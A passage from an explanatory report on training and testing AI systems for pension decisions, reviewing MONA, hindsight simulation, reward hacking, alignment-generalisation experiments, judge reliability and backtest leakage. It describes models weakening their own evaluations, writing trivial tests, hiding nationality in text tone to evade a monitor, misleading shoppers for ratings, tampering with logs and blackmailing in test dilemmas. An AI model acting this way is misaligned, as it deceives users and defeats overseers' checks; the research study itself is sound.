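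Outcome-based feedback lets an overseer reward a good decision without understanding it, which is a great advantage when the model knows more than the overseer. Process-based feedback loses this advantage. It suits school mathematics, where some of the early research took place, because an evaluator can check whether each line of a solution follows from the previous one. But when a step is a forecast such as "Shares will return 4% a year after inflation", an evaluator can only judge whether it seems reasonable.

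### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not have wanted. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish two forms of it in *MONA*. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action scores well, as when a chatbot flatters its user. In multi-step reward hacking, the high score requires a combination of two or more steps. This second form is usually harder to spot because an early step can look harmless while it weakens the evaluation of a later one.

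Suppose a pension model first proposes how the trustees should measure its performance, then picks a portfolio and gets a score on that measure. It can propose a demanding comparison fund, which the overseer rates 0.8, or an easy one, rated 0.7. The portfolio scores 0.5 against the demanding fund or 0.9 against the easy one. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the rewards from both steps, giving 1.3 for the demanding fund and 1.6 for the easy one, so the model learns to weaken its own evaluation.

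MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the reason to do this:

1. The model takes one step, such as proposing a comparison fund.
2. It receives any immediate reward for that step.
3. An overseer estimates how useful the step will be later, without seeing what happens next, and adds that estimate to the reward.
4. Training makes the step more or less likely on the basis of this sum alone. No reward from later steps flows back to it.

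Ordinary training maximises r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where r₁ is the reward for the current step. MONA maximises r₁ + A, where A is the overseer's approval. Under MONA, the demanding fund in the example scores higher, by 0.8 to 0.7.

Training with MONA is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to zero, which in an ordinary training run would give the worker's retirement no weight. Under MONA, the future counts only through the approval score, so the instructions for whoever gives that score have to include the year-by-year weights that the trustees approved.

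Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under this objective, the model has no incentive to influence later states or later rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for instance by persuading the overseer that a poor plan is a good one.

### What happened in three test environments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. The first two settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google.

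In the first setting, the model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model wrote better code but had a lower measured score, so a developer who saw only the measured scores would have picked the worse model.

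In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor, because it had learned to hide the information in the tone of the rewritten text. When the researchers changed a Welsh applicant to an English one, the model described the same income and expenses more negatively. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

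The monitor seems to have made little difference. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinarily trained model still hid the information. They suspect the model tended not to mention nationality even before training.

The third setting was a simple grid in which a program pushes blocks into a hole. A camera is supposed to end the task after one block, but the program can obstruct the camera's view and score twice. Programs that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but a fully short-sighted one did not. When the researchers added larger random errors to the overseer's approval, the program needed to plan more steps ahead to do the task well, but some planning lengths still gave good performance without cheating.

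These results support the mechanism but come from very small problems. The two language-model settings had only two steps each, and the researchers designed all three settings so that cheating would be rewarded.

### What MONA gives up

A MONA model will almost by definition earn less measured reward than an ordinarily trained one. It also cannot easily learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a mistake and later brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers do not recommend MONA for current systems in general, but say it may suit special cases where even a low rate of disguised failures is unacceptable.

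An AI trained on people's judgments of its decisions, instead of the results, may not learn good decisions that those people don't understand. This would be a smaller loss for a pension scheme than for a Go-playing system, which can test a strange move by playing many games. Nobody can replay forty years of markets to find out whether a strange portfolio was a good one. Trustees also have to be able to justify what they do with other people's money, which is hard to do with a portfolio they don't understand.

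A more serious limitation for pensions is that a binding decision can be a single step. MONA does not prevent reward hacking within one step, and Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step too small to do unacceptable damage by itself. Committing a fund to a toll road for twenty years could do that much damage. A developer can divide the preparation into small steps (choose the assumptions, list the options, test each one, recommend) and have someone score each of them, but the commitment itself stays large, so the scheme needs other protection for it.

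The source of the approval also matters. Farquhar and colleagues rank six sources roughly from safest to least safe, and the second column shows what each would be for a pension proposal.

| Basis of the approval | What the overseer would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's own plan | Ask whether the step would help if the trustees did the rest themselves | Rules out anything the trustees could not carry out |
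| The overseer's prediction | Estimate how useful the step is if the model continues | The estimate may be wrong |
| A stronger predictor | Ask a research team or a prediction market | It may predict a high score without reporting that the score comes from cheating |
| A simulation in which the overseer takes the later steps | Simulate the fund with trustees making later decisions | The model may nudge trustees into completing a hack |
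| A simulation in which the model takes the later steps | Simulate the fund with the model in charge | Most of the protection disappears |
| The real outcome | Wait and see | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

The researchers used the second kind in their main language-model experiments and expect it to often be the right choice. In the loan setting, they also tried basing approval on simulated outcomes, with a frozen copy of a model making the final decision. The model being trained soon learned to convey nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summary. A pension developer who replaces the evaluator's judgment with the output of an economic simulator would be using a method closer to the bottom of this table.

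### Showing evaluators a simulated outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) raises the opposite concern, that the evaluator's guess about the future is the weak point because the AI system can influence it. Its method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they judge, so they don't have to guess.

They define two values for any piece of advice:

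- The foresight value is the benefit a person expects, given what they believe after talking to the AI system.
- The hindsight value is the benefit expected by a world model, which is a program that simulates what happens next. Its information about the facts can be kept separate from the conversation.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the shop's chatbot claims that one model has it, the customer might see a 90% chance of a benefit of 1 and a 10% chance of −1, so the foresight value of buying it is 0.8. The hindsight value is −1, because the television doesn't have 8K. An honest answer leads the customer to buy nothing, which is worth 0 in both foresight and hindsight. The customer would therefore rate the lie above the honest answer immediately, but below it in hindsight.

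Training runs as follows:

1. The chatbot answers a user's questions about three options.
2. The user chooses one of them or none.
3. The world model simulates the result of that choice.
4. An evaluator who has seen the result compares this interaction with another and picks the better one.
5. The developer trains the chatbot to produce more interactions like the preferred ones.

Liang and colleagues tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. The chatbots were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B served as both the simulated user and the world model. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,200 further examples for testing. They scored the true benefit as 0 if the user bought nothing and −1 if the purchase failed to meet the user's requirement. If the purchase met the requirement,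 the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

The shopping results for Llama-2-7B, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, were:

| Feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulation by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a simulation by the chatbot's own, weaker model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

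When models were trained on immediate feedback, users' satisfaction rose while the true benefit to them fell. Training on hindsight feedback left users less satisfied but better off, and most of that gain remained with a weaker simulator.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two Llama-3-8B chatbots. Immediately after deciding, people rated the two about equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the other. Once buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. Of the people who used the first chatbot, 64% regretted their decision, compared with 23% for the second.

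This is good evidence, from both real and simulated people, that immediate ratings can reward misleading advice. But the real participants had been told what to look for and were choosing from an imaginary catalogue. The outcome was also a fact that already existed when they chose. When a worker asks whether to give up a guaranteed income for a lump sum, the outcome depends partly on conditions in 2066, which nobody can know yet.

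### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that the method removes the incentive to mislead even if the simulator is inaccurate. If the simulator never sees what the chatbot told the user, a false claim cannot improve the simulated outcome of a given choice. The result with the weaker simulator supports their argument.

The protection is less complete in practice because evaluators in the experiments considered the conversation as well as the outcome, so a charming explanation could still earn some credit. A developer could reduce this by showing evaluators only the decision and its result, but then the evaluators couldn't penalise a lie that happened to do no harm.

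A wrong simulator also rewards the chatbot for steering people towards whatever the simulator overrates, even if the chatbot deceives no one. Suppose fund A will earn 3% a year after inflation and fund B will earn 2.5%, but the simulator assumes B will earn 4%. For the worker who pays in £3,000 a year, the simulated pot is £226,000 from A and £285,000 from B, so training favours B. The true pot from B would be £202,000. The chatbot could sincerely describe both funds in line with the simulator and still cost the worker £24,000. Every other member who took the same advice would also end up with less than A would have given them.

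Liang and colleagues also prove that feedback gets closer to the ideal as the simulation covers more years. Their bound on the error from stopping after N steps is

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest possible reward − lowest possible reward) / (1 − γ).

The simulation leaves out a share γᴺ⁺¹ of the total weight. At a discount rate of 2% a year, γ is about 0.98, so a five-year simulation leaves out 89% of the weight. Reducing that to 10% requires simulating about 116 years. The proof covers only the years left out and assumes the simulated years are correct. Extending a pension simulation therefore reduces the error from omitted years but adds years in which the simulator can be wrong.

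Honesty needs separate protection under any method that rewards outcomes. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) point out that a system graded only on results would learn to deceive people for their own good. A chatbot that exaggerates the risk of poverty may get members to save more, and a simulation would show them better off. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a limit that no improvement in outcomes can outweigh.

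Farquhar and colleagues disagree with using hindsight simulation for very capable systems. They think it treats flattery, a single-step problem, but risks bringing back multi-step problems, as simulated outcomes did in their loan test. They would keep judging decisions by foresight and address flattery in other ways.

Hindsight simulation and MONA can each be useful to a pension scheme, though neither supplies the missing forty years of results. Hindsight simulation suits guidance to members when the relevant consequence is simple and nearly certain, such as an exit charge or the loss of a guarantee. MONA suits a model that prepares investment decisions over many steps, where a small early choice can distort later evaluations.

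### Whether outcome-based training would win anyway

Christiano accepts that process-based feedback may be safer but worries that it will produce weaker models. Running an engineer's code is a very useful way to evaluate it, and this test becomes more useful as the engineer gets better and the evaluator understands less. Organisations that refuse to train on outcomes could lose to competitors that do.

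Christiano also expects outcome-based training to create a conflict between the overseer and the model. Such training rewards good code, but it also rewards hiding evidence of trouble, altering logs and manipulating the users whose reports count toward the reward. A company that later discovers the tampering may label those cases as bad and train on them. The model might then learn not to tamper, or it might learn only to avoid tampering that the company would later discover. Both would look the same in the company's records. Christiano "wildly" guessed that there was a 40% chance of this becoming a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques.

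Ben Edelman, a computer scientist, replied that this requires companies to ignore a known danger. He argued that tampering is hard to hide completely, that some of the damage would reach the company's own profits, and that managers would react as they do to a dishonest employee. When another commenter compared the problem to climate change, Edelman granted that the comparison would be convincing if nearly all the harm fell on people other than the AI system's users, but he doubted that it would. Christiano answered that companies would notice some harm but would often choose the quick fix of training the system not to do whatever they had caught it doing.

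Boaz Barak, another computer scientist, thought companies would have separate models propose, write and test each feature, and would require each feature to improve a simple measure that people understand. Christiano agreed that this would help, but compared the overseer to someone with no software experience who has to settle a dispute between two senior engineers.

Edelman's condition matters a great deal for pensions. If a model's portfolio falls one percentage point short each year, the members bear the cost, and the trustees may need 36 years to notice, even with a good comparison fund. By then, the firm that supplied the model may have been sold, renamed or closed. Such a firm therefore has much less commercial reason to fix the problem than a company whose website crashes.

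No pension provider can train on retirement outcomes for 2066, so a rival that says it trains on outcomes will be using returns from the last year or the last three years. Its model may look better for a long time without being better. Trustees can reduce this competitive pressure by refusing to choose between suppliers on short performance records.

### Whether short tasks teach long-term behaviour

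With either kind of feedback, a developer trains a model on short tasks and hopes that it will behave well on long ones. Christiano's account of how AI development might go wrong prompted a debate about this between him and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher.

Ngo argued that developers could not train directly on tasks whose results take months or years to appear. Instead, they would train a model to follow a wide range of instructions on short tasks, and it would then follow new instructions over longer periods. He thought it natural for a model to learn to do what people intend, because it sees instructions during training but may never observe its reward. A motive learned this way would not be biased towards goals that are easy to measure.

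Christiano thought that "do what the instruction-giver would rate highly" was at least as natural a lesson for a model to learn as following the instructions. It fits the training data as well or better, and the two lessons lead to different behavior only when the overseer can be fooled. A pension model that had learned to follow instructions would report that a forecast is weak, while one that had learned to seek high ratings would report it only if the trustees were likely to find out.

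They also disagreed about how much checks before and during use would help. Ngo expected people to put far more effort into evaluating a finished system than into scoring each training example, with academic fields studying the most powerful systems. He also argued that selecting models by their long-term results is slow, so it would put little pressure on them to fool those evaluations. Christiano replied that developers design training so that models do well in evaluation, and that the feedback in training and in evaluation will be much alike.

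He imagined training on people's judgments after one week, testing on their judgments after one year, and caring about their judgments after a hundred years. Even then, he saw a significant chance that the system would work for a year but not indefinitely. He did not think the jumps in time alone made the problem hopeless, since one month is more than two million times as long as one second, while two years is only 24 times as long as one month.

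On that scale, forty years is 20 times two years, but the ratio understates how much more the world will change over the longer period. A developer also can't test a forty-year task and correct the model if it fails, as they can with a two-year task. Ngo's strongest evidence would have come from long evaluations, which aren't available for pensions.

Neither man was certain. Christiano often argued to pessimists that real effort had at least a 25% or 50% chance of producing a good motive, and to optimists that the chance was at most 50% or 75%.

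Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that AI has the least advantage in long-term strategy. Better analysis greatly improves a forecast for next week, but over longer periods many complex systems become so unpredictable that a sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule. They also note that the training signal may shrink exponentially with the number of steps. If each monthly decision has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, only 0.8% of forty-year training runs will finish.

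They therefore expect the most useful systems to have short-term objectives, with people setting strategy. In the "AI Advisor" model, the system proposes a decision and explains how it would improve something that people can measure. In the "AI CEO" model, users have to follow a strategy they cannot evaluate until it is finished, which gives a pension scheme good reason to prefer the advisor model.

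Some of their evidence is weak. They cite Swedish army test scores, on which heads of large companies averaged lower than doctors, and infer that cognitive skill matters less for long-term decisions. Christiano objected that chief executives also differ in experience and other abilities, so the scores are very little evidence for this. Another commenter pointed out that wealth and technology have kept growing for a long time rather than settling into random fluctuation, so long-term planning could still be useful.

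Barak and Edelman also argued that a model rewarded separately for each task would not write a faulty test now to make a later task easier. The MONA experiment with test cases supports this, but the result depended on rewarding the steps separately. Ordinary training across both steps did lead the model to write faulty tests that made the second step easier. When Barak and Edelman wrote, reinforcement learning had had little success outside games and other simple settings. Laboratories have since scaled up outcome-based training across many kinds of task, so developers can no longer assume that a capable model was trained only on short-term objectives.

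### What carried over in the 2026 experiments

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how far good behaviour extends beyond the situations a model was trained on. They mostly used the older Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their main tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

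Researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI system refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas. This only reduced the misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it reached about 1%.

A quite different set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice, worked equally well with only 3 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read), compared with about 85 million in the largest set of dilemmas. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate went back up to 19%.

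In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training directly on cases like the test lowered the rate of misbehavior on that test but not on the separate audit measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have it. A pension developer who trains a model on the audit questions could therefore get a clean audit without improving how the model behaves elsewhere.

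Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) complicate these results in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. This fits Christiano's point that the same short-term examples can support more than one lesson.

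OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results with a similar method. Training on documents about misaligned AI systems made a model less aligned in closely related tests, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, models that had read aligned documents scored about the same as models that had read misaligned ones. These results don't directly contradict Anthropic's, because the documents and models were different, but a developer should not expect documents about good behaviour to work in every setting.

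These experiments all tested transfer from one kind of situation to another, and none had a delay of years between a decision and its consequences. They give reason to train on varied cases and on explanations, such as why a cohort that cannot vote still counts. They do not establish that a model which explains this well in 2026 will protect that cohort in 2046. Kutasov and colleagues add that their methods do not replace good reinforcement learning and would not stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that encourages it.

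### How reliable the judges are

Process-based feedback is only as good as the judgment of the people or models that give it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured the quality of such judgment in choosing between proposals for AI safety research, a task whose results also take time to appear. Experienced researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers reported strong confidence.

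In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. An experienced human would agree on an estimated 77%, and guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten percentage points either way, so the score is clearly below the human estimate and barely distinguishable from chance. The human estimate may be somewhat high, because the benchmark leaves out pairs on which the researchers were less confident.

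A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the model had enough time. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model used few tokens and could not search the web. Trustees approving a forty-year commitment can give their evaluators weeks.

Using more judges helps if their mistakes are independent. If fifteen judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote will be right about 79% of the time. But fifteen copies of the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, and so may fifteen actuaries with the same training. If all the judges favour confident forecasts, adding more of them only trains the AI being judged more strongly to sound confident.

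The benchmark cannot show how well models judge pension policy. Its proposals come from another field, and it measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. An evaluator can also check much more in a pension proposal than in a research proposal.

| Part of the proposal | Can an evaluator judge it in 2026? |
|---|---|
| Charges, arithmetic and legal limits | Yes, by checking documents and repeating the calculations |
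| Approved weights, end date and results for each cohort | Yes, from the code and its output |
| Whether the reasons support the recommendation | Often, with enough time, though experts will disagree |
| Whether 4% is the right return to assume | Only by comparison with other forecasts |
| Whether tax, employers and family life will change enough to matter | Hardly at all |

A scheme can test its evaluators on the first three rows before anyone retires. It could take 100 sound proposals and plant an error in half of them, such as a fee left out, a cohort missing from the results or a monthly γ used for yearly decisions, without telling the evaluators which half. It would then measure the share of planted errors they find and the number of sound proposals they wrongly reject. If a model gives the feedback, the scheme should repeat the test with errors written by the model being trained, since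 those are the errors the feedback model will need to catch.

For the last two rows, the assumptions should come from outside the development team, as they would for projected income, and evaluators should not reward a proposal for a more attractive forecast. This stops the model from learning to choose optimistic numbers, but the numbers can still be wrong. If every evaluator accepts an assumed return of 4% and the true return is 3%, even a model with perfect approval scores will leave the worker with less money than planned.

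## Testing a system on past data and simulated futures

Before a system handles any money, trustees can also test it on past data, where the results are already known, and on simulated futures, where a computer produces a forty-year result in seconds. There is very little real data from the past, and although simulators can supply any amount of data, all of it follows from somebody's assumptions.

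### How a backtest works

A backtest runs a decision system on past data as if the later data were unknown. To test a system on a career as long as that of the worker who joins in 2026, the trustees would:

1. Choose a start date, such as January 1986, and give the system only what people knew then.
2. Record the portfolio it picks for a 25-year-old.
3. Add the year's contribution and apply the returns that markets actually produced.
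4. Move on a year, add the newly published information, and repeat to the end of 2025.
5. Compare the final pot with what a simple rule, such as a fixed mix of shares and bonds, would have earned.

This gives the trustees a real forty-year outcome, which no training signal can offer. Unfortunately, it gives them only one.

### How little history there is

A century of data contains two and a half separate 40-year periods. A supplier may well present as evidence the results from all 61 overlapping periods, from years 1–40 to years 61–100. But neighbouring periods share 39 of their 40 years, so one good decade improves dozens of results.

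Analysts often try to get around the shortage of long-run data by estimating monthly returns, which are plentiful, and compounding them. Others use a bootstrap, which builds thousands of artificial histories by drawing months at random from the real one. Dzemski, Farago and colleagues (2025) prove in *Long-Run Stock Return Distributions* that neither method overcomes the shortage. In their simplest case, averaging the separate forty-year log returns gives exactly the same answer as averaging the monthly log returns and scaling up, so the more frequent data add no precision. The error also grows with the length of the forecast.

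With 120 years of data and a volatility of 15% a year, the standard error of the estimated forty-year return is 40 × 0.15 / √120, or about 0.55 on the logarithmic scale. Two standard errors are about a factor of three. If we estimate from the data that £1 invested for forty years typically grows to £4, the true figure could easily be £1.30 or £12.

Data from more countries help, but each added country provides less new information than a fully independent one would, because markets tend to fall together. Dzemski and colleagues calculate that if a common factor explains about a third of the variation in returns, a large group of countries provides about three times as much information as one country. Thirty countries with a century of data each would then provide as much information as about 300 years of data from one country, or seven to eight separate 40-year periods.

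### What other countries' histories change

Much of the reassuring evidence on long-run share returns comes from the United States, which has a long, unbroken record and an unusually successful market. In *Stocks for the Long Run?*, Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2021) assembled about 2,700 years of returns from 39 developed countries, including periods of war, hyperinflation and stock exchange closure that earlier research often left out. They classified countries as developed using only evidence available at the time, so countries that later failed stayed in the sample.

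A bootstrap on these data gave an estimated 12.1% chance that someone who invests in shares for 30 years will lose money after inflation. Using American data alone, the estimate was 1.2%. Japan had the world's largest stock market at the end of 1989, and over the next 30 years it lost 21% after inflation. Based on the American data, the chance of a result that bad is 0.5%.

Dzemski and colleagues went over similar ground with 21 countries from 1900 to 2020 and added 90% confidence intervals, shown here in brackets.

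| Return over 30 years, after inflation | All 21 countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A bad result (5th percentile) | −55% (−80% to −3%) | +14% (−57% to +204%) |
| The middle result (median) | +307% (+104% to +709%) | +597% (+192% to +1,566%) |

The American interval is so wide that US data alone cannot rule out a one-in-twenty chance of losing more than half. The worldwide interval for a bad result lies entirely below zero, so the chance of a 30-year loss is probably above 5%, but the 12.1% estimate is imprecise. It is also unclear whether America is really different or was just lucky. The gap between the American and worldwide results is statistically significant for bad outcomes but not for the median, and nearly all the differences between countries lose significance once Dzemski and colleagues correct for having tested so many.

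A backtest on American shares is therefore an easy test for a system to pass. Adding other countries makes the test harder and more informative, but it still gives trustees only a few independent results.

### How later information gets into a backtest

Look-ahead leakage occurs when information from after the test date reaches the system. A simple formula uses only the data it is given, so its developer can prevent most leakage by supplying only data from before the test date. But a language model trained in 2026 was trained on text about the 2008 crash, even if the test shows it only data up to 2007. Developers backtesting a language model therefore need to control both the last date in the data it receives during the test and the last date in its training data.

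Developers usually publish a training cutoff, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this date is a guide for users, not a guarantee that the model knows nothing later. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 reported no record of a 2023 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. When told in the prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, the model gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since a visit was already under discussion in October. The release date is a safer limit, although a company can still add newer facts to a chatbot's hidden instructions.

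Search tools can also leak information about later events into a test. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded anything after December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. Even if every page is old, the ranking can depend on what became important later. Financial databases can leak later information when they replace original figures with revised ones. Enron drastically restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures. A pension backtest should use a fixed archive that contains each number as it was first published.

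The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. In 2021, it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a tester in 2025 includes that question because its answer is known, the answer must be no, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and 10% in another had flaws of this kind. A pension test has the same flaw if it covers only funds and stock markets that still exist in 2026. The tester should choose the funds and markets from a list drawn up at the start date.

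Even without leakage, a backtest can reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 who picks one winner for the next presidential election and bases every other political forecast on that guess. This strategy beats a careful forecaster half the time and fails badly otherwise. When the data cover only two and a half forty-year periods, the portfolio that scores best in a backtest may well be an extreme bet that happened to pay off.

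### Measuring the leak

The usual check for leakage is whether a model scores better on events before its training cutoff than on events after it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is uninformative. They scored five leading models only on questions settled after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. A model legitimately has more relevant knowledge about the months just after its cutoff than about later ones, which produces the same pattern as leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone can't distinguish this legitimate advantage from leakage, however many questions the tester adds.

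Even slight leakage can greatly improve a system's score on past data. Suppose that, without leakage, the system gives an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. The Brier score, a common penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, is 0.6² = 0.36. If half-remembered facts move the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the penalty falls by three-quarters, to 0.3² = 0.09. In general, moving the forecast a share w of the way to the truth removes a share w(2 − w) of the penalty. The absolute reduction is largest where the forecast without leakage was furthest from the outcome, which for a pension fund means crashes and inflation shocks.

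Zhang and Stadie tested the effect of leaked outcomes by training two copies of an open model on the same 95 million tokens, with one difference. Documents about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes in one copy's data and omitted them in the other's. The gap between the copies was about zero for questions with no such documents and grew with the number of documents per question. At 64 documents per question, the gap was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth.

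An auditor needs an outside reference to measure leakage in a commercial model. One option is the model's cutoff. Without leakage, error should rise gradually across the cutoff, so a sudden rise suggests leakage. Another option is a similar model known to be free of leakage for the period. Zhang and Stadie ran forecasting tests on leading models and found one clear jump in error, for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, but their tests could have missed smaller leaks in the other models.

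These methods offer little help with a forty-year backtest. A model finished in 2026 cannot be tested on forty years of later outcomes until 2066, and a clean reference model would need training data that end in 1986 or earlier. Zhang and Stadie also cite evidence that telling a model to forget what it knows fails to suppress recall.

### Training on later data can make forecasts worse

Leakage doesn't always improve a backtest. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that forecast returns from past numbers instead of text. Each type of model had yearly versions, each trained separately on data up to a later cutoff. For each historical forecast, the study compared the version trained only on earlier data with versions whose training data ran past the forecast date, giving them all the same input.

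Among models trained on American returns, the later versions had larger errors in 18 of 20 comparisons for the US market. Moving the cutoff a year later slightly reduced the average error if it stayed before the forecast date, but moving it past the forecast date increased the error by much more. The later versions also produced worse portfolios, with a median loss equivalent to giving up a guaranteed 1.77 percentage points of return a year in the United States and 2.14 points elsewhere. When the training data covered companies worldwide, the effects were mixed, with a small median improvement for the US market.

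Simple algebra explains how this can happen. If e is the error of the clean forecast and d is the change that later training makes to it, the new squared error is

(e − d)² = e² − 2ed + d².

The change helps only if 2ed is larger than d² on average, so it must be in the right direction and not too large. Later training changed the forecasts a great deal, but most of the change did not correct their errors. The comparison is imperfect because each version was trained from scratch and might differ for other reasons.

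With text, the result can be the opposite. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, had language models classify 61,290 company news headlines as good, bad or neutral for the share price. The extra signal from a model trained on later data predicted next-day returns, which were 0.26 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in that signal. The results probably differ because a headline names a company, whose fate a model can recall, while a list of returns is much harder to recognise.

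Trustees therefore can't correct a leaky backtest by subtracting a standard amount from the score, because they may not know whether the error raised or lowered it. Chen and colleagues also point out that a forecast made with training data from after the forecast date breaks the rules of the test even if the forecast is poor.

### Language models whose training stops at a date

The cleanest remedy is to train a language model only on text from before a chosen date. Researchers have built several families of these models, with cutoffs from 1913 to 2024.

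| | DatedGPT | ChronoGPT-Instruct | TypewriterLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.3 billion parameters | Similar to a 1.8-billion-parameter model | 7.24 billion parameters |
| Training text | About 100 billion tokens for each model | 70 billion tokens | 54 billion tokens, from 1700 to 1913 |
| Cutoffs | Every year from 2013 to 2024 | Every year from 1999 to 2024 | 1913 |
| Longest possible backtest by the end of 2026 | About 13 years | About 27 years | About 113 years |

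Filtering the main training text is not enough, because models also need examples of how to answer questions, and these are normally written by modern people or AI systems. Yan and colleagues had a language model turn each year's documents into questions and answers, using only words from the source document and a short list of connecting words. For ChronoGPT-Instruct, described in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), He, Lv and colleagues instead screened existing conversations with GPT-4.1 and kept only those it classified with high confidence as possible before 2000.

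Datasets of old text can contain information from after their cutoff date. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) had to remove library stamps, catalogue entries and other notes that modern archives had added to the scanned books used to train TypewriterLM. They report that another team's 13-billion-parameter model, with a 1930 cutoff, could name who was US president in 1936.

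The strongest checks of a cutoff measure the probability a model assigns to text from different years. Yan and colleagues used company headlines and found that this probability started to fall at each model's cutoff. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with 2,344 historical events. TypewriterLM assigned lower probabilities to text about events after 1913, while a modern model showed much less change. He and colleagues had their models complete lists of US presidents. None named a president elected after its cutoff, but the models also missed 16 of the 83 answers they should have known, so some of their failures to name later presidents may reflect weakness rather than ignorance of the future.

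The same weakness limits what we can learn from these models about the systems a scheme would use. In one trading test, ChronoGPT-Instruct earned a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, against 1.76 for an ordinary model. He and colleagues conclude that at least 54% of the predictability in the news remains without leakage. The gap could come from leakage or from a difference in ability, since one of the ordinary models they used for comparison had trained on about 31 times as much text. TypewriterLM scored 28% on hard science questions, most of which had four options, so it did barely better than guessing, while a smaller modern model scored 52%. If TypewriterLM managed a pension from 1914 and did badly, nobody could tell whether the task was hard without hindsight or the model was not capable enough.

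The best use of date-limited models is probably to compare two from the same family. A scheme could run the 2013 and 2024 versions of DatedGPT on the same backtest and treat the difference in scores as a rough estimate of how much leakage raises them on that task. A large difference would be a good reason to distrust a frontier model's score, but a small one would be only mildly reassuring, because larger models tend to memorise more of what they read. The clean test for a frontier model is to forecast events that haven't happened yet, but those forecasts are hard to score when the answers are decades away.

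### How a scenario generator works

An economic scenario generator is a program that produces many possible futures for the things a pension depends on, such as share returns, interest rates and inflation. A typical one works like this:

1. Its developers choose equations that link each year's values to the previous year's and to random shocks.
2. They set the constants, such as the average return on shares, using historical data, expert judgment or both.
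3. The program draws a set of random shocks and calculates the first year's values.
4. It repeats this for each later year, which completes one scenario.
5. It starts again with new shocks until it has thousands of scenarios.

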